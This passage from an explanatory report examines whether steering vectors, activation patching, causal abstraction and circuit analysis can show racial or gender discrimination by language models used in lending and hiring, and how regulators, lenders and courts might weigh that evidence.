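| Black names, denied | White average | Approval | Few reversed |

Tripathy and Buckmann see this asymmetry as a directional bias that tests of outputs cannot detect. Part of it may have a simpler explanation. If the push toward the Black average merely lowered an applicant's chances, and the opposite push raised them, reversals should appear in the first and last rows. Gemma reversed decisions only in the first row, but the denied applications may have been further from the threshold. Measuring how far each push moved the logits would separate the two explanations better than counting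 reversals.

The other two models also approved the two groups at similar rates and showed differences that grew through the layers. However, Qwen2.5-14B had the opposite asymmetry. Steering was most effective on applications with Black names, and it worked in later layers. Steering produced no reliable reversals in Llama-3.1-8B, because when it was strong, the model could no longer answer coherently with one of the two letters. If the asymmetry came from a stereotype common to the models' training data, it should point the same way in Gemma and Qwen.

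The researchers ran two further tests to show that the vector carried information about race and not just noise. In the first, called cross-layer steering, they took the vector from a late layer of Gemma, where steering had no effect, and added it at layer 24, where steering worked. The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at α = 10, which the researchers take as proof that the late layers still carry a signal relevant to the decision. But late-layer vectors are much longer, so at the same α, adding the layer 46 vector changes the activations far more than adding the layer 24 vector. A fair comparison would give both vectors the same length.

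The second was a placebo test with pairs of names from the same racial group. These pairs produced much shorter difference vectors, which reversed far fewer decisions. This is good evidence that the two groups of names differ systematically inside the model. But the test does not show that the vector's direction matters more than the strength of the push, because a shorter vector again means a weaker push at the same α.

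Sparse autoencoders did not help explain the difference. The researchers searched four layers for features whose activity varied with race after adjusting for the financial details, but the features they found had no evident connection with race. The information may be spread over many features, or the dictionary of about 16,000 features may have been too small. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that changes to the prompt or light fine-tuning could make Gemma favor White names.

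### Encoding, capacity and use

Claims that a model encodes race, has the capacity to discriminate, or uses race differ in strength. A model *encodes* race if its activations differ with the racial association of a name. It has the *capacity* to discriminate if some change to those activations would change its decisions. It *uses* race if changing the name changes its decisions on the applications it receives. Tripathy and Buckmann demonstrated encoding and capacity, but they found almost no use in their own paired test.

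The name changed the answer in 22 of the pairs. Those changes split nearly evenly, so "unused" is accurate only on average.

It is easy to show that a model can be steered into denying a loan, because any model that can deny one has some internal state that leads to a denial, and a researcher who pushes hard enough in the right direction will reach it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar point about steering in general. A vector that reliably changes behavior lets a researcher control the model, but it may mix several concepts or work by a route the model does not normally use.

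### How hard the researchers pushed

If the average difference is 1 percent of the size of an activation, then α = 40 adds a vector 40 percent as large as the activation, which is a bigger shift than any change of name produces. The paired test is in effect the experiment at α = 1, where the decisions hardly changed.

Researchers can check whether an intervention keeps a model's activations within their normal range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for a Gemma 3 model using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. Activations from different prompts almost always had a similarity of at least 0.997, and the interventions kept it above 0.99. Adding a vector 40 percent as long as an activation and at right angles to it would lower the similarity to about 0.93. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that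 the strongest mortgage steering pushed Gemma's activations well outside the range that applications normally produce.

Other steering experiments have also used vectors far beyond the natural size. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. They compared prompts whose examples demonstrated the task with prompts whose examples had scrambled answers. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and steering at the natural size did little. Inserting the real activation from the correct prompt at the same layer produced less than 2 percent of the improvement from patching all the remaining layers. Steering therefore changed the answers without recreating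 the state the model enters when it does the task by itself.

Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to track a changing state through a series of moves, edited its internal record of the state, and checked whether it applied the next move to the edited value. The model did this 80 percent of the time in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent for similar edits in random directions. In a mortgage model, a comparable result would show that later layers use the edited activation as information about the applicant's race, not just as a push toward "deny".

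*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often create activations outside the normal range. These are harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but they can mislead by activating pathways that ordinary inputs never use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) found signs of this in at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions on unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. That is reassuring about patching, which inserts values from real inputs, but less so about a push 40 times the natural size.

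A useful control would be to steer the model with vectors of the same length in other directions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that steering vectors shifted behavior in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while controls of the same length had almost no effect. But in experiments by Shih and colleagues, only Llama responded selectively to the task's own vector. Qwen also responded to several other vectors of the same length, so an auditor has to run this control on each model.

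In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) address the problem of steering strength by scaling each vector so that a coefficient between −1 and 1 covers the range of gender or racial signal the model shows on a separate set of texts. They then remove explicit references to gender or race from the test prompts, steer the model, and measure how fast its answer changes as the coefficient varies.

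In the credit-scoring task, stating the applicant's gender changed Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of bad credit by less than 1 percentage point. Steering gave a sensitivity score of 5 points, with men more likely to get a prediction of bad credit. On college admissions and medical questions, both methods found little bias, so the steering test does not flag every model as biased.

Their courtroom task is harder to interpret. Models had to convict or acquit a defendant on the basis of a quotation, in either African American or mainstream White English. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, the results for Black compared with White defendants were:

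| Test | Effect on convictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Changing the dialect | +2.9 |
| Stating the speaker's race | −14.7 |
| Steering with a vector from dialects | +19.7 |
| Steering with a vector from texts about racial identity | +4.6 |

Cyberey and colleagues stress that the two steering results agree in direction, unlike the two tests of outputs. But the steering results differ by a factor of four, and the model convicted speakers less often when the prompt described them as Black. Scaling also solves only part of the original problem, because a name on a loan application may cover only a small part of the range used to calibrate the vector.

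### What a supervisor would say

A lender may change a model after a financial supervisor approves it, by rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning the model on its own loans. The changed model might no longer show the parity found in the approved version. If the model retains a racial signal that can affect its decisions, the supervisor could treat the signal as a risk to manage, without accusing anyone of discrimination.

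There is good evidence that parity can be fragile. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an audit in which models recommended denial more often for Black applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals, so a lender that dropped this instruction might bring the gap back. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, warn that such instructions may hide a bias without removing it. They found gaps in loan terms when the prompt stated the applicant's race, and editing the model's internals reduced these gaps by a third on average.

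Fine-tuning can make a model behave worse even when the data look harmless. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was acceptable in its own context, but training raised the failure rate on a gender-equality test from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29–51 percent, depending on the model. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found large differences between base models given the same fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B was fairly robust, while Gemma-7B was more vulnerable. A supervisor would therefore want to know in advance how vulnerable a lender's model is.

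Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators ask vendors to show that adding demographic vectors at the layers that matter most does not systematically change decisions. The proposal does not limit how strongly the vectors are added, and without a limit almost any model could fail. A supervisor could also require lenders to repeat the paired test after every change, which is cheaper and measures the harm directly. The internal test would be worth adding if it warned of problems before a lender made the change.

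### What a lender would answer

A lender accused of discrimination would say that it treated Black and White applicants alike, and that a claim requires an adverse outcome. It would add that any model that can read names will represent them. A loan officer also sees the name on the file, and people don't call that discrimination if the name doesn't affect the decision.

Removing the information could even do harm. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 models on word associations. An unbiased model would link "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons half of the time, but the 70-billion-parameter base model did so 64 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 91 percent. Experiments on smaller versions suggested that the tuned model represented "black" as a color rather than a race. When the researchers inserted activations from a prompt about race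 into the tuned 8-billion-parameter model, its rate fell from 97 to 71 percent. The tests covered word associations and not loan decisions, but they show that a stronger representation of race can go with less biased output.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, report a similar problem with models that recommend books, films and games. They reduced the difference between Qwen3-32B's internal representations of male and female users almost eightfold, but the difference between the film lists it recommended to the two groups rose from 0.36 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 means identical lists. Karvonen and Marks had more success when they removed race and gender directions from hiring models, so lenders and supervisors cannot assume either that such an edit will help or that it will fail.

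The lender's answer is a strong defense of past decisions, but it does not address the supervisor's worry about the next version of the model, for which the lender has no paired test yet.

### Whether latent sensitivity predicts later disparities

The two readings differ on a factual question that could be tested. Researchers could take many models that pass a paired test, measure how sensitive each is to realistically sized pushes on its activations, then let lenders adapt the models as they normally would. If the more sensitive models later developed larger racial gaps in deployment, the supervisor would have a reason to test activations. If not, the lender could fairly call the sensitivity irrelevant. No published study appears to have done this.

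The closest evidence is mixed. Cyberey and colleagues report that steering detected bias their first test of outputs had missed, and that a second test, with stronger implicit gender cues, also revealed it. This supports the supervisor, although the second test used the same models and simulated tasks, not later versions in deployment. Lu and colleagues found only a weak relation between how far a user's stated gender, age or race shifted the activations and how much it changed the recommendations, with average correlations from 0.04 to 0.22 across nine combinations of attribute and product.

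*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared the status that eight models associate with Chilean surnames to how they treat applicants with those surnames. When forced to guess, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than common ones, but it scored otherwise identical applications almost exactly the same. Across the models, the correlation between association and treatment was 0.20, but with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. X also measured associations through the models' answers, so the result is not direct evidence about activations.

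A study of deployed models would need to be much larger. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80 percent probability takes about 85 models, and Tripathy and Buckmann used three. The researchers would also have to measure sensitivity under more than one prompt. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) reduced the racial gap in a small Gemma model's admissions decisions by 37 to 57 percent by editing its representation of race, but found that the representation could change with the format of the prompt. A vector measured on the approved prompt might therefore miss the representation the model uses after a lender rewrites the prompt. The study should also compare the internal measure with a broader set of paired tests that use realistic prompts. If those tests predict later gaps equally well, a supervisor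 does not need the model's weights.

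## Whether internal routes match the routes the law distinguishes

Suppose an auditor with access to a model's weights has traced the influence of names on its scores to a few attention heads. Before calling this discrimination, the auditor has to decide whether the influence is permissible, such as credit for a better degree, or impermissible. Path-specific fairness makes this distinction on a causal graph of facts about people, where one route runs from race through education to the score and another runs through the name. Patching measures routes between the components of a program, which don't correspond to the routes in that graph.

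### Most of the permissible route lies outside the model

On the route from race through education to the score, the model computes only the last step.

Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, puts this formally. A structural causal model has an equation for each variable, which sets its value from its causes. For hiring, the equations look roughly like this:

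- education = f(race, other causes)
- name = g(race, other causes)
- score = h(education, name, other causes)

An ordinary predictor replaces only the last equation and takes the others from the world. Plečko proves that if such a predictor takes over from human decision-makers, every change in the size of the direct and indirect effects comes from the new last equation. But a language model that has to invent a typical applicant also supplies its own version of the arrow from race to education. Plečko studies models in this role, using questions about drug use, chronic disease and income. A résumé screener is like an ordinary predictor in this respect, because it reads the applicant's education from the résumé.

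Recall the applicant who scored 70, and who would have scored 65 with the education of someone from another racial group. To calculate that effect of 5 points, an auditor has to:

1. work out what education this applicant would have had in the other group;
2. put that education into the résumé and leave the name alone;
3. run the model and read off the score.

The auditor needs the network only for step 3, and completes that step just by running it. Patching could show which heads turned the degree into points, but the effect would still be 5 points. No activation contains the answer to step 1, because the model has no information about the schools this person might have gone to.

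Researchers who generate altered profiles automatically face the same problem. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) points out that changing only the protected attribute leaves every feature that depends on it at its old value. It instead has a language model also update the features that the attribute could plausibly affect. It checks the results against a causal graph that an algorithm learned from the data, but treats agreement as a practical proxy, not as evidence of exact causal effects. That caution seems right, because in the case study in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), no graph-learning method, with or without a language model, reliably recovered the pathway on which the fairness conclusion depended.

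Internal analysis can answer the narrower question of which parts of the text drove the score. But when those parts are separate lines on a résumé, an auditor can answer it without internal analysis by swapping the name, changing the degree, and rerunning the model after each edit. Patching relies on the same edits. If the two résumés in a patching experiment differ only in the name, everything in the trace is part of the name's effect. If they also differ in the degree, the trace mixes the two effects until the auditor varies the name and degree separately. Which social route the experiment tests therefore depends on the edits to the text, not on the network.

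### A name that makes an applicant look qualified

Labels on internal components can hide this. Suppose an auditor finds a direction in the activations along which strong résumés score high and weak ones score low, and labels it "qualified". As in the earlier example, "yes" leads by 1.2 logits when a résumé has a White-coded name and by 0.9 when the same résumé has a Black-coded name. The reading on the "qualified" direction also falls, from 4.0 to 3.5. When the auditor repeats the run with the White-coded name but sets this reading to 3.5, the lead drops to 0.95. So 0.25 of the total effect of 0.3, or five sixths, passes through the "qualified" direction.

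The two résumés list the same degree and the same jobs, so in the hiring graph the effect through the applicant's qualifications is zero and the whole 0.3 gap is an effect of the name. The "qualified" direction is a step within the arrow from name to score. It reflects the model's estimate of the applicant, which the name lowered. An employer who attributed five sixths of the gap to qualifications would be confusing that estimate with the qualifications themselves.

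A manager who thinks less of an applicant's abilities because of a name, and rejects the applicant for lack of ability, has still treated that person worse because of race. This is statistical discrimination, and an assumption that is accurate for the group on average is no defense under Title VII. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not make women pay more into a pension fund than men, even though women live longer on average. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the inferences they observed in hiring models reflect accurate or inaccurate beliefs about groups, but a disparate treatment claim may not depend on the answer.

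Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for something like the "qualified" direction in three real models. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for sentences typical of a novice, and called the result the expertise vector. They then asked the models 2,000 work-related questions, adding a phrase about who was asking. A relevant profession raised the expertise reading in nearly every case, and demographic phrases also shifted it. For example, the smallest model gave higher readings for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. However, the researchers also report no significant differences by gender or race, so the evidence on those two attributes is weak.

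The evidence that the vector can affect hiring is much stronger. The models had to accept or reject 111 applicants for a technology job while the researchers pushed the activations toward "expert" or "novice". The table shows the percentage of applicants accepted.

| Model | Pushed toward "expert" | No push | Pushed toward "novice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
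| Llama-3-8B | 98.9 | 95.3 | 41.2 |

Demographics change perceived expertise, and perceived expertise changes hiring, but these two findings don't establish that demographics change hiring through perceived expertise. A name might lower the expertise reading by too little to affect any decision, or another route might cancel its effect. Llama's acceptance rate fell by more than half when the researchers pushed the model toward "novice", yet they found that its ordinary decisions depended on other attributes. To establish the chain, they would have to change the name, patch only the expertise reading, and measure how much of the name's effect on hiring the patch reproduced.

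If they did find such a chain, it would count as bias under their own definition, whatever the vector is called. They treat race and gender as irrelevant to competence once profession and education are fixed, so an effect of race on the expertise reading would be a fault in the model.

The "qualified" label in the invented example could even be correct. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, describe an automated system that labels neurons by collecting the texts that activate a neuron most, having a language model propose descriptions, and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activity. Such a label summarizes what the neuron responds to, and Dasdan and colleagues stress that it does not establish what the neuron causes. A neuron that responds mostly to strong résumés and slightly to names would fit the label "qualified"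 but could still carry most of a name's effect.

A label can also make the use of a job-related skill look like the use of ethnicity. Suppose a job requires Spanish, and adding fluent Spanish to an application activates a feature labeled "Hispanic", which raises the score. The trace runs through a feature named after an ethnic group, but the application changed only in a skill the job requires.

A trace that starts from a permissible qualification can also miss discrimination. Suppose a master's degree adds 0.5 logits to the lead when the name is White-coded and 0.3 when it is Black-coded, much as tuned models in the experiment by Wang and colleagues gave different groups different credit for the same skills. On either résumé, the auditor would find a route from the degree to the answer and might conclude that the model was rewarding education. The difference of 0.2 is an effect of the name,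 and the auditor would see it only by comparing the two résumés. The auditor could also find it without access to the weights by testing four versions of the résumé, using each name with and without the degree.

### Components that carry several things at once

In the cases so far, the auditor could measure how much of an effect passes through a component. When the name and the degree affect the same component, the auditor may be unable to determine how much of its output is due to each. For example, a neuron might output the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. If the name and the degree each add 0.8 to the input, together they produce an output of 0.6, but either one alone produces zero. The 0.6 depends on both, and dividing it between them raises the same problem of order that came up with qualifications and proxies in the hiring example.

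Real networks contain thousands of such neurons. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, make the shared part explicit for the MLP blocks in GPT-2. In outline, they write

MLP(attention output + earlier stream) = MLP(attention output) + MLP(earlier stream) + compensation

where the compensation term is whatever is left over when the two inputs are processed separately. In the invented neuron, the compensation is the entire 0.6. The equation is exact only because this term absorbs everything that the routes do jointly.

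They also found that circuits include paths for abilities the researchers were not looking for. If some of the example texts for a skill happen to involve arithmetic, the circuit may include paths for arithmetic. To filter these out, they extracted circuits from each text and from two altered versions that lacked the skill, and kept the paths that appeared only in the original text's circuit. Removing the few hundred paths left for a skill stopped GPT-2 from producing its original answer on almost every text, whereas removing 500 random paths did far less damage. The method evidently isolates something important, but what it isolates depends on the altered texts. An auditor who wanted the paths for "name" as opposed to "degree" would need texts that differ in name but match in degree, so the separation would again come from editing the input.

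In the social graph, data generally cannot separate two routes that share a recanting witness such as education, because a person cannot have two different educations at once. Inside a network, path patching can measure both routes, because a researcher can send one version of a head's output to one later component and a different version to another. But each version is still a single list of numbers that reflects the name and the degree together.

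*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) instead defines the effect by an intervention on the path itself, so the effect can be identified even when there is a recanting witness. This seems closer to what path patching does. But it is a different quantity from the effect under the standard definition, so two experts could each correctly calculate "the effect through education" and report different numbers.

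### Testing a label with causal abstraction

Defenders of internal analysis have a good reply to the problem of labels because labels can be tested. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model, with variables that people understand, correctly describes a more complicated system. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that a network carries out an algorithm if interventions on the algorithm's variables and on their counterparts in the network have matching effects.

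The usual test is an interchange intervention, which amounts to activation patching on both systems at once. Suppose the hypothesis is that a screener first computes Q, whether the applicant is qualified, from the degree and experience alone, and then answers "yes" if Q is true. The auditor would:

1. choose a weak résumé as the base and a strong one as the source;
2. give Q in the hypothesis its value from the source, so that the predicted answer for the base changes from "no" to "yes";
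3. run the network on the base, but replace the proposed counterpart of Q with its value from the source;
4. check whether the network now answers "yes" too.

The share of pairs on which the two agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

This test can expose the mistake in the "qualified" example if the auditor includes pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. The degree and experience are the same in both, so Q is the same and the hypothesis predicts no change, but the lead of "yes" falls from 1.2 to 0.95. The answer stays the same, so the auditor would have to compare logits or use borderline résumés to notice the change. A better hypothesis would have Q depend on the name as well. Its graph would run from name to perceived qualification to answer, showing that the name affects the decision.

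Causal abstraction can therefore correct a component's label, which improves on naming the component after the texts that activate it, but it can't supply the missing arrow from race to education. The mistake was exposed using the same pairs as an ordinary paired test, with a patch added.

Geiger and colleagues also discuss when a component represents something. The component must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and it must be possible for the component to misrepresent the thing. On this account, an auditor could say that the "qualified" direction represents qualifications and misrepresents those of applicants with Black-coded names. But the auditor could equally say that it correctly represents qualifications marked down for certain names, and this second description fits the network better. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that calling something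 a misrepresentation seems to require preferring a simpler and possibly less accurate description, and they suggest reasons one might do so, such as its usefulness for prediction. A court's reason would presumably be that the employer says it is hiring on qualifications, a fact about the employer that no experiment on the network can establish.

### Mappings that fit too much

Researchers rarely find a variable like Q in a single neuron, so they usually have to search for it. The most common method is distributed alignment search, which *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes. The method rotates the activations for the base and the source into new coordinates, swaps a few of those coordinates, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the model. The researcher keeps the model fixed and trains the rotation until the outputs match the hypothesis, which means fitting the correspondence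 that the test is supposed to check.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, some mapping will match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, provided the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Roughly, every input produces a distinct activation, so a flexible enough mapping can identify the input from its activation and change that activation to one that produces the required output. A match can therefore come from the mapping rather than from how the network solves the task.

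They confirmed this on a task in which the model reads about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. With complex mappings, they reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to do the task. An expert free to use such mappings might "show" that a screener uses only qualifications, and an opposing expert might "show" that the same screener uses only race.

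One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations, and another is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network may, in a minimal sense, implement algorithms that tell us little about it, but they hold that a good explanation should predict what the system will do in untested situations. An auditor would therefore fix the mapping before testing it on names, jobs and résumé formats that were not used to find it.

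Simple mappings are safer but can also fail. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are". They searched Pythia-1B for a variable that carries out this rule and found one using a linear mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Swapping this variable reliably shifted the model toward the singular or plural verb. But the mapping had linked two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes male from female subjects and one that pushes the verb toward singular or plural. Rotations alone worked less well, though the researchers prove that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

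A hiring screener that can read names probably has an internal direction that separates Black-coded from White-coded names, and it must have some way of changing its answer from "yes" to "no". A search for a race variable could link the two and appear to find one that controls hiring, even in a model that treats the names identically.

In a second experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that appeared to carry the one when the model added two-digit numbers. Swapping it could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they deleted the two dimensions their search had found, the model still got 98.8 percent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 percent before. This is strong evidence that the model barely relied on the variable, but not proof, because models sometimes compensate for a deleted part. As a similar control, an auditor who claims to have found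 a race variable should delete it and check whether the effect of changing names disappears.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even perfect agreement under matching interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each variable is represented. An expert who testifies that a model "computes qualifications in layer 20" therefore needs evidence for the location as well as for the algorithm.

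### What a trace supports about one applicant

A lawsuit is usually about what happened to particular people, while most experiments on activations report averages. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about a model's internals by the evidence they require, following Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals. For a résumé screener, the three would look like this:

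| Claim | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The race a name signals can be read from layer 20. | Association | A probe |
| Replacing this head's output lowers the lead of "yes" on these résumés, on average. | Intervention | Activation patching |
| This applicant would have been accepted if the model had not rated her less qualified because of her name. | Counterfactual | A structural model that specifies what stays fixed |

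Evidence for one type of claim does not establish a stronger type. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the experiments behind them supported. A typical mistake is to call a set of components "the" circuit for a behavior because patching them changes that behavior. The experiment shows that changing those components is enough to shift the output, but changing other components might do the same, and the behavior might persist without the ones the researcher found.

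They consider counterfactual claims about a single prompt largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for one important claim here, that the model would have answered differently if the applicant had had another name. If the employer has kept the model, the prompt and the settings, an expert can test this by running the applicant's résumé again under another name, repeating each version to account for any randomness in the output. The counterfactual in the table is harder to test because it refers to the model's rating of the applicant. The expert would have to restore that rating and nothing else, which requires knowing exactly which activations represent it.

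### Cues that an auditor cannot edit out

Swapping a name is easy because the name is a separate piece of text that carries no information about the applicant's abilities. Other cues are harder to isolate. Dialect runs through every sentence of a cover letter, and rewriting the letter in mainstream English may also change its tone, its length and how educated the writer seems. Hofmann and colleagues reported in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) that language models respond to this cue. A career gap can act as a proxy for sex or disability because it often reflects childcare or illness. There is no text to swap, so an auditor can close the gap only by inventing a job, which adds experience, or by moving the dates, which makes the experience more or less recent.

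Internal methods could help show whether the model was responding to race or to something else about the writing. An auditor could leave an applicant's letter unchanged, remove a direction associated with race from the model's activations while it reads the letter, and see whether the score changes. Karvonen and Marks did much the same with résumés that mentioned historically Black colleges.

A career gap raises the same kind of question. A model might mark an applicant down because their skills may be out of date, which an employer could defend, or because the gap suggests that the applicant is a mother. Editing the résumé can partly separate these reasons. The auditor could put the same gap on résumés with male and female names, or add a line that explains it. If the gap lowers women's scores more than men's, the auditor doesn't need to examine the model's internals. But the penalty might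 be the same for both names because the model infers caregiving from the gap itself. If removing a direction derived from statements about parenthood eliminated the penalty, that would be evidence the edits had not provided.

This kind of evidence is more useful to a plaintiff than to an employer, because it can support the claim that a model treated an ambiguous cue as a sign of a protected attribute. An employer cannot use it to show the opposite when only the name was changed, because the name still caused the effect, whichever component the effect passed through.

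The direction would first have to pass several checks. It should work on letters and jobs that the auditor did not use to find it. Removing it should not change the credit the model gives for an actual degree or an extra year of experience, which the auditor can verify by editing those lines. Changes of the same size that remove other directions should not have the same effect. Dialect will probably be a hard case. In the courtroom experiment by Cyberey and colleagues, the dialect vector had a much larger effect than the racial-identity vector, perhaps because it carried much besides race, such as formality or apparent schooling.

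## Whether two auditors would find the same route

An expert might derive a direction for race that passes all of these checks, or trace a name's influence to five attention heads. Either finding would still depend on that expert's choice of prompts, patching method and cutoff for what counts as important. An opposing expert could make different but defensible choices and report a different route.

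Such disagreements do less harm in research than in litigation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behavior in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Researchers can wait for a third paper, but a court has to decide on the evidence the parties bring. Each party chooses its own expert, who can try several analyses and submit only the one that helps. If 28 percent of the defensible analyses support a party's story, an expert who tries five at random has an 81 percent chance of finding at least one.

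### A test of 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often defensible analyses disagree. The study covers only one small model, GPT-2 small, and one task, which is unrelated to discrimination. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary".

An analyst searching for the circuit behind this ability has to make seven choices. Mahale took every option from published work and committed to a public plan before running the main experiment. The plan covered 18,480 combinations of these options. One of the seven methods for ranking connections crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the rule for setting the circuit's size, so the remaining 7,561 produced a finding.

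Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement that a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. There were nine possible statements, each combining the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) with how spread out it was (sparse, moderate or widely distributed).

The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random lead to different statements. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five attribute its behavior to the early layers, three to the late layers and two to the middle layers. They form 45 pairs. Ten pairs agree on the early layers, three on the late layers and one on the middle layers, so the other 31 disagree, a flip rate of 69 percent. In general,

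flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of analyses, n is the number that support a given statement, and the sum runs over all the statements.

Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2 percent. With nine statements, the rate could hardly exceed 89 percent even if all were equally common. The most common statement, from 41.1 percent of the analyses, described a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, from 28.5 percent, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. These two statements contradict each other, although they concern the same model and task.

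The circuits also had little in common. Mahale measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 4 percent. At that overlap, two circuits of 200 connections each would share about 15.

An obvious remedy is to make every analyst use the same settings, but standardizing any one choice helps only a little:

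| Choice | Options that ran | Flip rate if every analyst makes the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| How to score a circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| What to put in place of removed activations | 7 | 70.1% |
| How to rank connections | 6 | 70.2% |
| How strict a cutoff to use for the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to alter the prompt for comparison | 4 | 70.9% |
| Which version of the prompts to use | 2 | 72.3% |
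| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 | 73.1% |

Standardizing either the replacement activations or the altered prompts would hardly change how often the statements disagree, even though the two together explained 79 percent of the variation in circuit size. A regulator guided by circuit size could therefore easily standardize the wrong thing.

In the strictest comparison, Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The analyses still disagreed about the layers 27.1 percent of the time. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, more than a third of the total, all led to the same statement, but at each smaller size the flip rate was between 34 and 58 percent. Those rates were calculated with size left in the statement, which makes little difference here.

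### How far the result reaches

Mahale had planned a replication on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it by August 2026. Nobody knows whether the flip rate would be higher or lower in a large model that screens résumés.

The circuits had a flip rate of 27.5 percent, compared with 42.3 percent for random sets of connections of the same size, so they were not arbitrary. Their flip rate was lower at every size up to 200 connections. Above that size the random sets were more consistent, but only because a large random set touches nearly every component and so almost always leads to the same statement.

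The grid also includes analyses that an expert would struggle to defend in court. A third of the findings came from circuits of ten connections, and the smallest circuits picked the correct one of two names only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Requiring a minimum accuracy would exclude them but might not reduce the disagreement much, since circuits of 1,000 and 2,000 connections had higher flip rates (51 and 57 percent) than circuits of ten (45 percent).

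Mahale proposes that a company wanting to file such a statement should list all the defensible analyses, publish the code that turns circuits into statements, and report the share of analyses that support the most common statement. The company could file that statement only if the share were at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. Even with α at 20 percent, the share would have to be at least 80 percent, about twice the 41.1 percent that Mahale observed. A much simpler statement with only two possible values reached 72.9 percent and would also fail.

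The rule spares a regulator from having to decide which analysis is correct. But the company still draws up the list, and could pad it with near-copies of a favorable analysis. It could also word the statement so vaguely that every analysis supports it. The rule would work better if opponents could add analyses to the list and challenge the wording.

### Why defensible analyses disagree

Some of the disagreement may be unavoidable, because several circuits can explain the same behavior equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment on networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for researchers to check every candidate explanation. The researchers found multiple circuits that reproduced the behavior without error, and multiple interpretations of each circuit. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically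 with network size.

Two auditors could find different routes for the same behavior, a problem researchers call non-identifiability. Suppose ten attention heads carry a name's influence and any six of them are enough to reproduce it. One auditor could name six heads, and another could name six that overlap with the first set in only two. Both circuits would reproduce the influence, and more data would not settle which auditor was right.

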